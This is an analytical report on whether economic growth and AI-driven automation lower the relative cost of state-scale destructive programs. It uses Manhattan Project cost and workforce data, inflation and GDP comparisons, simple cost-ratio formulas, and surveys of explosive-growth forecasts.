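# Economic growth and the falling relative cost of state-scale weapons programs

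## The argument and the Manhattan Project as its yardstick

The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. It is the standard example of a *state-scale program*, a project that so far only governments have had the money, labor and industrial plant to carry out. Since about 2000, a number of scientists, technologists and philosophers have argued that this barrier is weakening because economies grow and equipment gets cheaper, and that artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up both trends. A destructive project that once took a great power's wartime mobilization could then become affordable for a poor state or a company, and perhaps eventually for a small group or one person. How likely this is depends on several separate claims about costs, motives and defenses, and on what made the first atomic bombs so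 expensive.

### What the money bought

Most of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on factories, as the historian Alex Wellerstein shows in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). The figures come from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or item | Cost (millions of dollars of the time) | Share of total | Part of that cost spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
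| Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Back-up plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford were built to produce fissile material, the nuclear explosive itself. Wellerstein puts these plants at some 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. (The two sites add up to 84 percent, or about 75 percent without the Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities.) Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, made up 4 percent, though most popular accounts focus on it.

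The official history splits each sum into "plant" and "operations" but defines neither. Wellerstein guesses that plant covers construction and other one-off purchases, while operations covers running costs such as wages and electricity. If so, 73 percent of the money built a production system and 27 percent ran it, which makes it hard to put a price on a single weapon. The Brookings Institution's study of American nuclear spending divides the total by the four devices it counts up to August 1945, but that average is a poor guide to what a fifth device would have cost, because most of the money went into plant.

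Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes its workforce figures from a once-secret personnel volume of the *Manhattan District History*, the project's own record. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, averaging 20 percent a month among construction workers at Hanford, so far more people worked on the project in total. There were about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 and, by Wellerstein's estimate, 485,000 by August 1945. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives well over 600,000 people, which appears to be the count of hires. That count runs past the end of the war and may include some people twice. A better measure of the labor is person-years, which the philosopher Toby Ord puts at about 220,000 in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), with about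 two thirds of them in construction.

These proportions are why Wellerstein calls the bomb a project of industrial production more than of scientific research. Oppenheimer made much the same point to Congress in 1945, saying that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein argues that German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building an industrial program. Later accounts dwell on the physics partly because of secrecy. The government could release the basic science because physicists everywhere already knew it, but the official report of 1945 left out the hard-won engineering know-how. Although Soviet spies had obtained much of the American work, the Soviet Union still had to build the factories, and its program employed some 600,000 people, by estimates that Wellerstein cites.

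Ord distinguishes obstacles that yield to "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, from those that yield to "grind", steady progress that money and ordinary labor can buy. All the scientific work made up only 8 percent of the project's cost. But no budget could have produced many more first-rate physicists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war, so the dollar figures understate how hard the scientific part was.

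Part of the Manhattan Project's cost came from going first and in a hurry. The United States paid for several approaches in parallel because nobody knew which would work, and its three years of major effort remain the fastest of any nuclear weapons production program, according to Wellerstein's encyclopedia entry *The Manhattan Project*. A later program with more time might cost less, but it might also cost more because it would lack the wartime motivation of the original. The technology executive Nathan Myhrvold points out in *Strategic Terrorism* (2013) that the war led talented people to volunteer and to take personal risks that a peacetime employer could not have asked of them. The United States could bear the cost, which Ord equates with nine days of its war spending and which was about a third of what it spent on tanks.

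Wellerstein complains in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that hardly a week passes without someone calling for a new Manhattan Project, whether for cancer, solar power or something else. This report uses the project more narrowly, as a measure of the effort needed to build nuclear weapons, which has so far kept them in the hands of governments.

### Four premises and a conclusion

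According to Myhrvold, the high cost of nuclear weapons helped safety by keeping the number of parties who could use them very small. Each leader who could launch them was also responsible for a large, complex state that had a great deal to lose from a reprisal. The argument is that economic growth will undo this protection.

1. AI-driven growth and cheaper inputs lower the *relative cost* of a *fixed capability*, that is, the cost of a given destructive result divided by the resources of whoever might pay for it.
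2. For some such capabilities, cost is the *binding constraint*: the obstacle that actually stops a program, so that easing any other obstacle changes nothing.
3. Some of the newly *capable actors* (states, firms, groups or people who could complete the program if they chose to and nobody stopped them) would build such weapons and use them.
4. Defense and monitoring will not grow fast enough to offset this.

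**Conclusion:** as economies grow, so does the probability that somebody causes destruction on a scale that was once possible only for great powers.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. More money does not help a group that is held back by a lack of scarce skills, and the number of capable actors does not matter if none of the new ones wants the weapon.

The Second World War offers mixed evidence on the second premise. In early 1942, German Army Ordnance judged a bomb technically feasible but turned down a major effort because of the expense, the risks and the time it would take in a war that Germany expected to win soon. Wellerstein reads this as a decision about resources rather than a failure of physics. British scientists likewise thought the undertaking very risky for Britain in wartime, though feasible for the United States. Both cases suggest that cost was a constraint, at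 least together with time. The United States had the money from the start but lacked conviction. It spent only about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years, then more than a hundred times as much in the next three, once the government had committed itself.

A critic can accept that nearly everything gets cheaper and still reject the conclusion. On this view, lack of money seldom kept small groups from mass destruction. They lacked skilled people, materials and organization, and most had no wish to do it. Growth that gives a dangerous group a billion dollars also gives vastly more to the governments that would have to stop it, and richer people will pay more to stay alive. A project on the scale of Oak Ridge is also very hard to hide, and lack of money probably never prevented projects small enough to hide.

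That last point is a problem for the argument, because the premises have to be true of the *same* capability. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post about the falling price of AI systems, distinguishes weapons whose cost lies mostly in expertise from weapons whose cost lies mostly in physical materials. AI could supply the expertise, but someone who got all of it for free would still face the physical cost of a nuclear program, which the post treats as irreducible. So cost is most clearly the obstacle where the plant is large and monitors have the best chance of noticing it. Where a program is easy to conceal, the obstacle has more often been a lack of skill. The argument therefore needs either a capability between these cases, too expensive for small actors today yet easy to overlook, or so much growth that a plant on the scale of the Manhattan Project no longer stands out. A single capability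 that meets every condition would be enough, because the second premise is limited to "some".

### Who has made the argument

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) gave the worry its modern form. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had also tended to require large-scale activity. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials, so individuals could misuse them. Because the products might copy themselves, the damage could far exceed the effort. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a similar argument in *Our Final Century* (2003), which The Spectator (2003) reviewed as a warning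 about individuals and small groups with ever more advanced technology. Rees told the journalist Stefania Maurizi in an interview that nuclear arsenals had required so much money, intellect and industrial plant that until recently only great powers could build them, while the new technologies needed only small-scale equipment.

Rees also bet $400 on it against the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to Long Now's *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020*, Rees would win if a single act of bioterror or "bioerror" caused a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. In June 2021, as the last such period was ending, Rees's article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) appeared under the question of whether it was time to decide a winner. The bet was not a clean test of the argument about costs, because an accident in a well-funded state laboratory would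 also have counted.

Myhrvold turned the idea into an explicit claim about price. Fortune's *From technology executive to counterterrorism expert* (2013) reports that he had written most of the paper before 2006 without meaning to publish it. He argues that through most of history, from bronze swords to the Manhattan Project, more lethal weapons required larger investments and a larger industrial base. The Manhattan Project was comparable in manpower and capital cost to the entire prewar American car industry. He describes the cost as then "falling many orders of magnitude in just a generation." *The Next Generation of Terrorism* (2013), published by Myhrvold's company, Intellectual Ventures, refers to a falling "cost of lethality." The claim goes further than his evidence. He gives no series of prices for any fixed capability at this point in the paper, and one of the trends he lists, the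 scattering of Soviet weapons after 1991, concerns theft and loss of control, which can make a bomb cheap to obtain without making bombs cheaper to build.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) shifted the emphasis from price to the number of people with access. Ord wrote that cheap, widely available biotechnology would help a great many honest users, but that "democratization also means proliferation", because a larger pool of people with access to a technique is more likely to include someone who means harm. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes the passage in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* and objects that it falls short of an argument. Ord gives an example of a group with violent aims, but needs to show that progress will give such groups the *means* to cause an existential catastrophe, and on that point mostly asks what would happen if it did. Thorstad is right that the burden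 of proof is on Ord. Still, as a reader replied under the post, amateurs' inability to do this today is weak evidence about the 2080s, and Ord's estimate covers the whole period to 2100.

AI entered the argument as a possible answer to Thorstad's question about means. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, discusses it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that quotes Joy at length and takes a section title from him. Amodei observes that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated, because a person skilled enough to do it has usually trained for a long time and has a career to lose. An AI system that can guide an unskilled user through a complex process over weeks or months would break that link. Amodei is fairly cautious about the third premise. He thinks the best objection is that few people who could carry out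 such an attack would want to or would have the patience, and he would bet against attacks coming as soon as they become widely possible. But he calls the rarity of such people a flimsy protection, because one attacker among millions of people over several years would be enough.

This argument is about expertise and hardly involves money. Most of the earlier writers also reached their conclusions by contrasting the bomb's huge factories with technologies that need none. The further claim that growth could make even the factories affordable depends on the case for AI-driven growth.

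### Two neighboring claims

The cost argument differs from the claim that some new discovery will be easy to exploit from the day it is made. Joy comes close to making that claim, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis relies on a case of that kind, in which the discovery would be dangerous without any fall in price. The cost argument is about how long a capability that somebody already has at great expense will stay expensive. That makes it easier to test, because one can look up what past programs cost and whether later ones cost less. It also implies some warning, since governments would know of the weapon and could prepare for its spread before anyone else could afford it. Amodei holds versions of both views, since he also worries that a much stronger AI might discover dangers that nobody can yet create.

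The other related claim is that states will build more and worse weapons as they get richer. Ord suggests that the logic of deterrence could push superpowers or rogue states toward weapons that threaten everyone. Thorstad answers that nuclear arms already give states a far more targeted deterrent. Whoever is right, a nuclear power that doubles its arsenal does not increase the number of capable actors, and its rivals can still threaten it with retaliation or negotiate limits. Myhrvold, by contrast, fears groups with no territory to retaliate against. A poor state that can suddenly afford its first program is relevant to both debates, because it is a new capable actor but has a capital city and a government that others can deter.

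## What it means for a program to become relatively cheaper

A program's relative cost depends on its price and the buyer's resources, and both have changed since 1945. The Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion is equivalent to anywhere from about $27 billion to about $270 billion today. Both figures are correct, but they come from comparisons that measure different things.

### Four measures of one sum

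The *inflation-adjusted price* is the amount that would buy the same general basket of goods today. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) stood at 337.5 in October, against an average of about 18 in 1945. Consumer prices have risen nearly 19-fold, so $1.89 billion becomes about $35 billion. A broader index covering everything the economy produces has risen only about 14-fold, which gives $27 billion. Published estimates also vary with the index. Brookings arrived at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Wellerstein arrived at $30 billion in 2012 dollars, using an index of production workers' labor costs because most of the work was construction. Both chose indexes that had risen faster than consumer prices. Brookings also had to treat all the spending as if it occurred in 1944, the peak year, because the yearly costs of each site are apparently unknown.

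The *share of national output* compares a program's cost with the value of everything a country produces in a year. In 1945 the United States sold final goods and services worth $229.5 billion, according to *Gross domestic product*, a table in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That figure differs from gross domestic product (GDP) only by changes in inventories. The whole project cost about 0.8 percent of one year's output. American GDP was $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*, and has since grown to about $33 trillion. The same share of that is about $270 billion.

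Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give a smaller share of 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion when they wrote. Their figure covers the peak year alone, which accounted for only about half of the project's spending.

The *share of one actor's budget* measures a program's cost against the resources of whoever would pay for it, rather than those of the whole nation. In 1945 the payer was the US government at war. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris cites a Pentagon fact sheet's figure of $288 billion for the total American cost of the war, and Wellerstein calculates that $7 of every $1,000 went to the bomb. The federal government now spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so $35 billion would be half of one percent of its annual spending. Another reader points to the rescue of the insurer AIG in 2008 and 2009, for which the government put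 up as much as $184.5 billion, six times the cost of the Manhattan Project in Wellerstein's 2012 dollars. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year, by contrast, would have to spend all its revenue for three and a half years. Governments also have advantages that budget figures don't measure. As Berg and Ho note, the Manhattan Project had the legal power to put its orders ahead of everyone else's, which a private buyer with the same money would not have.

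*Hours of labor* expresses the cost as the hours of work the money would pay for. American factory workers earned roughly a dollar an hour in 1945, so the project cost about 1.9 billion hours of their pay. That is several times the hours people worked on the project, since much of the money went to suppliers of machinery, materials and power. Production and nonsupervisory workers in private industry earned an average of $32.86 an hour in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). At that rate, 1.9 billion hours would cost about $60 billion.

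| Measure | Manhattan Project at the time | Equivalent today | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted price | $1.89 billion | about $35 billion | comparing the sum with today's prices |
| Share of national output | 0.8% of one year's output | about $270 billion | judging how great an effort the country made |
| Share of one actor's budget | 0.7% of US war spending | varies; $35 billion is 0.5% of a year's federal spending | judging whether that actor could pay |
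| Hours of labor | about 1.9 billion hours | about $60 billion | comparing the cost with what people earn |

Spending $270 billion would take the same share of today's economic output as the Manhattan Project took of output in 1945. The figure is not an estimate of what the same factories would cost today. Berg and Ho use output shares in this way to work out how much computing power the US government could buy for AI with an effort as great as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. They find that it could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4. The cost argument instead concerns how the effort needed for a fixed purchase changes as the buyer gets richer, which calls for the third measure.

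How much cheaper a program has become depends heavily on the buyer. If a repeat of the project cost $35 billion, its price would only have kept up with consumer prices. For the United States as a whole, the cost would still have dropped from 0.8 percent of a year's output to 0.1 percent, a nearly eightfold fall. Measured in hours of ordinary work, it would have dropped only from 1.9 billion to 1.1 billion, or by a little over 40 percent. The gap exists partly because the population has more than doubled from about 140 million in 1945, so more people share the cost, and partly because hourly pay has grown more slowly than output per person. The program has therefore become much more affordable for the American state than for a fixed number of American workers pooling their wages.

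All these figures are adjustments of the original spending, not estimates of what the first atomic bomb would cost to build today. Only the records of later programs can show whether the real cost has risen or fallen.

### The ratio and how fast it can fall

Let *C* be the real cost of the program, in dollars of constant purchasing power, and let *W* be the real resources that the actor could draw on over the period of the program. The relative cost is *C*/*W*. If the actor's resources grow by a fraction *g* each year and the real cost of the program falls by a fraction *d*, then each year multiplies the top of the ratio by (1 − *d*) and the bottom by (1 + *g*). After *t* years:

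relative cost after *t* years = (*C*/*W*) × ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*

Two cases show how sensitive the result is. Both are illustrations with round numbers, and neither is a forecast.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in resources, *g* | 2% a year | 30% a year |
| Fall in real cost, *d* | 2% a year | 20% a year |
| Yearly multiplier | 0.961 | 0.615 |
| Relative cost after ten years, as a fraction of the start | 0.67 | 0.0078 (a 128-fold fall) |
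| Time for relative cost to halve | 17 years | 17 months |

In the fast case, growth in resources alone would cut the relative cost about 14-fold over the decade, and the fall in the program's own cost would cut it a further ninefold. These effects multiply, so moderate forecasts for each can produce an extreme forecast for the relative cost.

Suppose a group has $1 billion and wants a program that costs $35 billion. In the slow case, the program would still cost 23 times the group's wealth after ten years, and that wealth would take 89 years to overtake the cost. In the fast case, the group's wealth would overtake the cost after a little over seven years, and after ten years the program would cost about a quarter of that wealth.

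US output rose from $2.5 trillion in 1945 to $23.9 trillion in 2025, measured in 2017 dollars, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPCA)*. That is a 9.5-fold increase, or 2.9 percent a year. A program whose real cost stayed the same over that period would have become 9.5 times cheaper relative to the US economy. In the fast case, the same change would take less than five years instead of eighty. (The eightfold figure above is lower because consumer prices have risen faster than the broader price index used to calculate real GDP.)

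A large fall in the ratio can make no practical difference. If a program costs 10,000 times what a group has, a 128-fold fall still leaves it at 78 times, far out of reach. If a program costs 1.2 times what a small state can spare, a fall of a third makes it affordable. The number of new capable actors therefore depends on *g*, *d*, how many actors were already close to the threshold, and how much of their resources they would commit. A government has much else to pay for, while a fanatical group might spend nearly everything it had.

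### Counting the same gain twice

The rate *d* measures only how fast a program's price falls relative to the general price level. If a program's price stays at $1 billion while prices in general rise by 3 percent a year, its real cost falls by 2.9 percent a year. If its price and all other prices fall by 3 percent, *d* is zero.

The growth rate must also exclude inflation. Inflation raises both the program's cost and the budget, so it cancels out of a correct ratio. An analyst who adjusts the cost for inflation but takes *g* from current-dollar figures will make the program look cheaper than it is. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current dollars but 4.3 percent after inflation. If the program's real cost stayed constant, ten years of growth at the first rate would reduce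 the ratio to 0.55 of its starting value, and ten years at the second to only 0.66.

A less obvious form of the same mistake is to count a general gain in productivity twice. Suppose that better machines let every worker in the economy produce twice as much, and that real wages and the buyer's resources double as a result. The program now takes half as many hours of labor, but each hour costs twice as much, so its real cost is the same as before. Its relative cost has halved because the buyer's resources have doubled. Counting the halving of labor as a further saving would make the program seem four times more affordable, but the higher income and the lower labor requirement both come from the same gain in productivity. A separate value for *d* is justified only if the program's inputs get cheaper faster than goods in general do. This matters for arguments about AI because the same systems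 that might cut the labor in a weapons program would also cut it in most other kinds of production.

### Inputs that growth makes dearer

*d* can also be negative, and the official price data contain many examples. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets most of its indexes to 100 for 1982–84, so they can be compared directly.

| Category | Index, October 2026 | Change relative to prices in general |
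|---|---|---|
| All items | 337.5 | none, by definition |
| Clothing | 138.4 | down 59% |
| Goods other than food and energy | 169.0 | down 50% |
| Electricity | 307.7 | down 9% |
| Energy as a whole | 340.1 | up 1% |
| Shelter | 432.7 | up 28% |
| Medical care services | 657.1 | up 95% |

Over those 43 years, the real price of ordinary manufactured goods fell by about 1.6 percent a year, while that of medical care rose by about 1.6 percent a year. These are consumer prices, and a weapons program buys different things. Still, the difference shows that growth does not make everything cheaper, and that the sign of *d* depends on what a program buys.

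The economist William Baumol gave one explanation, now called the *Baumol effect*. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or they would leave for those jobs. So when productivity rises elsewhere and pulls wages up, a concert becomes more expensive compared with a shirt. The same applies to any work that still needs a skilled person's time. A program consisting entirely of such work would always take the same number of hours, and its real cost would rise as fast as wages. A buyer whose resources grew at the same rate would be no closer to affording it.

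Land, permits and some raw materials become more expensive for a different reason. Their supply is limited, so when everyone becomes richer, buyers bid up the price and the owners collect the difference, which economists call a *resource rent*. If all buyers double their incomes and keep spending the same fraction on a fixed amount of land, its price doubles. Such inputs become less affordable for an actor whose wealth grows more slowly than average. Some inputs have no price until somebody can supply them. One of Wellerstein's readers observes that all the reserves of the world's central banks could not have bought a gram of plutonium in 1941. A material that governments refuse to license is similarly unavailable to a private buyer, however rich.

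Even a small share of scarce inputs puts a floor under the relative cost. Let *s* be the fraction of the program's starting cost that goes on inputs whose price rises exactly as fast as the actor's resources, and suppose that the program needs all its inputs in fixed proportions. The multiplier after *t* years is then:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*

The second term shrinks toward zero, but the first does not change. With *s* at 10 percent, ten years of the fast case make the program about nine times cheaper instead of 128 times. Raw materials made up 5 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and if only their cost had kept pace with the buyer's wealth, the program would be about 17 times cheaper. A forecaster may therefore know how fast some parts of a program are getting cheaper and still know little about the total, because the parts that stay scarce soon make up most of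 the cost.

The floor is somewhat less fixed than the formula implies, because high prices encourage people to use less of a scarce input, replace it or produce more of it. AI might also weaken the Baumol effect by doing work that has always taken a skilled person's time. The remaining scarcity would then shift toward physical inputs such as energy, for which AI is itself a large new source of demand. Berg and Ho cite an earlier estimate that power plants of more than three gigawatts have taken about five years to build, whereas the AI company xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months. They expect a determined government could shorten the wait for power considerably, partly by putting its own orders first. Other customers, including private groups, would then have to wait longer.

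### The same capability or the latest one

Military equipment prices seem to contradict the idea that weapons get cheaper. In *Augustine's Laws*, a satirical book of the 1980s, the aerospace executive Norman Augustine observed that the price of a combat aircraft had been rising about fourfold every ten years, far faster than defense budgets. Extending the trend, he predicted that the entire US defense budget would buy only one plane by 2054.

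Augustine's trend tracks the best aircraft available at each date. Each generation can do things the previous one could not, so buyers pay more partly because they are getting something different. The cost argument is about a fixed capability, which can get cheaper even as the best equipment gets more expensive. Both have happened in computing. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computation each year, which makes any given calculation about 23 percent cheaper annually. Yet training the most advanced AI models has become more expensive, because developers have increased the amount of computation much faster than its price has fallen. Falling costs therefore let more actors afford an old capability and let the richest ones pursue a new one.

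When a capability is held fixed, its relevant cost today is that of the cheapest present-day way to get the same result, whether or not it resembles the original machine. For example, the B-29, the bomber that carried the first atomic bombs, cost about $640,000, a figure that Wellerstein quotes from Wikipedia. That is about $12 million at today's consumer prices, far less than any modern bomber costs, but nobody could order a B-29 for that amount because the production lines no longer exist.

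A program's cost also has to include everything the attacker needs, including delivery systems. According to the same source, the United States built 3,970 B-29s for about $2.5 billion, more than it spent on the Manhattan Project, and Wellerstein notes that delivery systems accounted for most American nuclear spending in the Cold War. A fall in the cost of making a bomb would therefore reduce the cost of a complete nuclear force by a much smaller percentage.

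Augustine's observation becomes relevant when the result depends on an opponent. New combat aircraft cost so much partly because they have to survive newer defenses. A 1945 bomber could still carry the same load over the same distance, but it would be unlikely to get past a modern air force. The cost of a fixed amount of destruction against a defended target can therefore rise even while every component of the original weapon gets cheaper.

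## How far AI could raise wealth and cut costs

The fast case above assumed that a buyer's resources grow by 30 percent a year while a program's cost falls by 20 percent a year. No large economy has grown that fast for a decade. Throughout modern history, economies have been able to use their output to build more machines but not more workers. Some economists and AI researchers think AI would remove this limit, which could make such growth possible.

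### From automated labor to explosive growth

In the proposed mechanism, AI systems can do most of the work people do, so companies that spend their profits on more computers and robots add workers as well as equipment. Some of the new AI workers do research that makes all the others more productive, so each round of investment leaves more output to reinvest.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined the economic arguments that AI could cause explosive growth and reviewed nine objections. They call growth *explosive* when the world's output in a year is more than 30 percent above its previous annual peak. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent once machines do most jobs. Tom Davidson estimated in a 2021 report that the chance of explosive growth this century was 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI.

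Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers. The first is increasing returns to scale. In their model, output *Y* depends on technology *A* and capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

If AI can replace workers, *K* includes the computers and robots that do the work. With β equal to 1, doubling the capital doubles the output. Research improves *A*, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

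Here *I* is investment in research, and the ratio λ/φ measures how much extra research raises technology in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 from US data, at which doubling research eventually raises technology by about 25 percent. Growth keeps accelerating if β + λ/φ is greater than 1, which at this value requires a β above 0.68. With β at 1, an economy that doubles both its capital and its research ends up with about 2.5 times the output, so the next doubling comes sooner. Today people do most of the work and β, the exponent on capital, is only about 0.3, so the sum is about 0.6 and growth does not keep accelerating.

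The second driver is the number of AI workers, which could produce explosive growth even without technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy investing a fraction *s* of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). They estimate the cost at about $15,000 by combining the price of computing hardware with an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that price, the economy would have to invest 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have often done. But the $15,000 covers only computing, and the estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain. If a robot body raised the price to $40,000, the same formula would require an investment rate of 40 percent.

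The third driver is a one-time surge in output, which would happen if AI took over many tasks within a few years, even if growth later slowed.

Most objections to explosive growth concern things that investment cannot quickly multiply. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2018 that an economy can automate almost everything and still grow slowly, because the few essential tasks left over limit overall growth, an economy-wide version of the Baumol effect. Land and energy could be similar bottlenecks, and governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that critics rarely calculate how much growth a bottleneck would still allow, and that restrictions would have to be global and lasting to prevent explosive growth. The first point is fair, but anyone forecasting 30 percent growth also needs to explain how power plants and factories could be built that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu claim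 only that the objections fail to rule out explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100, which gives little reason to expect it in the next ten years.

### A technology explosion and an industrial one

The researcher Carl Shulman described much faster economic growth in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. The growth rate depends on how quickly machines can copy every part of the machine economy. Some living things copy themselves within days, so Shulman thinks one copy every few months could be a conservative estimate. An economy that doubled every six months would quadruple each year.

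Limited energy would eventually stop this growth. Shulman calculates that capturing 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person. That could run 50,000 computers with the abilities and efficiency of a human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots, for each person. It is roughly a thousand times the energy people use now, so reaching it would take about ten doublings. If output rose in step with energy use, an economy that doubled every six months would reach that limit in five years, and one that grew 30 percent a year would reach it in 26 years.

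Shulman argues that decades of better computers have not already sped up economic growth because computers have so far done only a small part of the economy's work. Doubling the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, and Shulman expects that response to grow as AI takes over more tasks. The number of AI chips is also still small. A top chip does about as much computation as one brain, so ten million more of them a year add little to a world of eight billion people. Slow growth today is therefore compatible with the theory that AI will speed growth up, but it cannot confirm it.

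The comparison with living things is the weakest part of Shulman's case. It shows that physics permits fast copying, but a machine economy would also have to copy its mines, chip factories and power plants. Shulman points to the speed of construction in China and Dubai, and argues that governments will allow more building when the profits are larger. He may be right about permits, but his argument gives less reason to expect faster delivery of specialized equipment, which takes years to make and install.

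*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) divides AI-driven growth into stages. In a *technology explosion*, AI takes over research and discoveries come much faster. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Williams (2026), sums up the claim as "a century of technological progress compressed into a decade". In the *industrial explosion* that follows, robots build factories that make more robots. A technology explosion would make the designs and calculations for a weapons program cheap, but construction firms and suppliers would still charge what they do now. Large plants would become cheap only in an industrial explosion.

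### Growth so far and what economists expect

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through the money companies spend on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts their spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mostly because much of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market brings the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

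Both figures measure extra demand and exclude productivity gains, which are the focus of the growth models. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) largely agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find small effects on productivity so far and attribute its recent improvement to causes that predate generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

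Economists also expect moderate growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above most official forecasts. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050.

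The table applies these rates to a program whose real cost stays the same. The last column gives the program's relative cost for a buyer whose resources grow as fast as the economy.

| Path | Growth a year | Size of economy after ten years | Relative cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' median forecast | 2.5% | 1.3 times | 78% of the start |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 1.4 times | 71% |
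| Top of their range for rapid progress | 7% | 2 times | 51% |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 14 times | 7% |
| Doubling every six months | 300% | about 1,000 times, reached in five years | 0.1% |

Ten years of growth at the economists' rates would add few buyers who were not already close to affording the program. With explosive growth over the same period, buyers who now have a fourteenth of the resources it requires could afford it.

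News about AI's abilities is not enough to determine which path is right. The 3.5 percent forecast already assumes the rapid scenario, so it would not rise just because that scenario became more likely. Respondents might now give that scenario more than a 14 percent chance, since the survey closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

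The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons. Some observed that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others said that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, or that power plants, data centers and robot factories take many years to build. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence, because every past economy depended on human workers, and AI is supposed to remove that limit. Construction time is a stronger objection, since better software does not directly remove it.

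Other estimates fall between the economists' forecasts and explosive growth. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates that language models would raise productivity by about 20 percent over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks exposed to the models (19.9 percent) by the projected productivity gain on those tasks (175 percent) and labor's share of costs (57 percent). That would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the economy's usual rate. The calculation assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed, so it leaves out the effects of robots and of AI that builds its own successors.

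Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has advanced fastest, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In a separate note, Narayanan writes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. The software example is better evidence than an analogy with electricity because it concerns AI itself, in the industry that has adopted it most fully.

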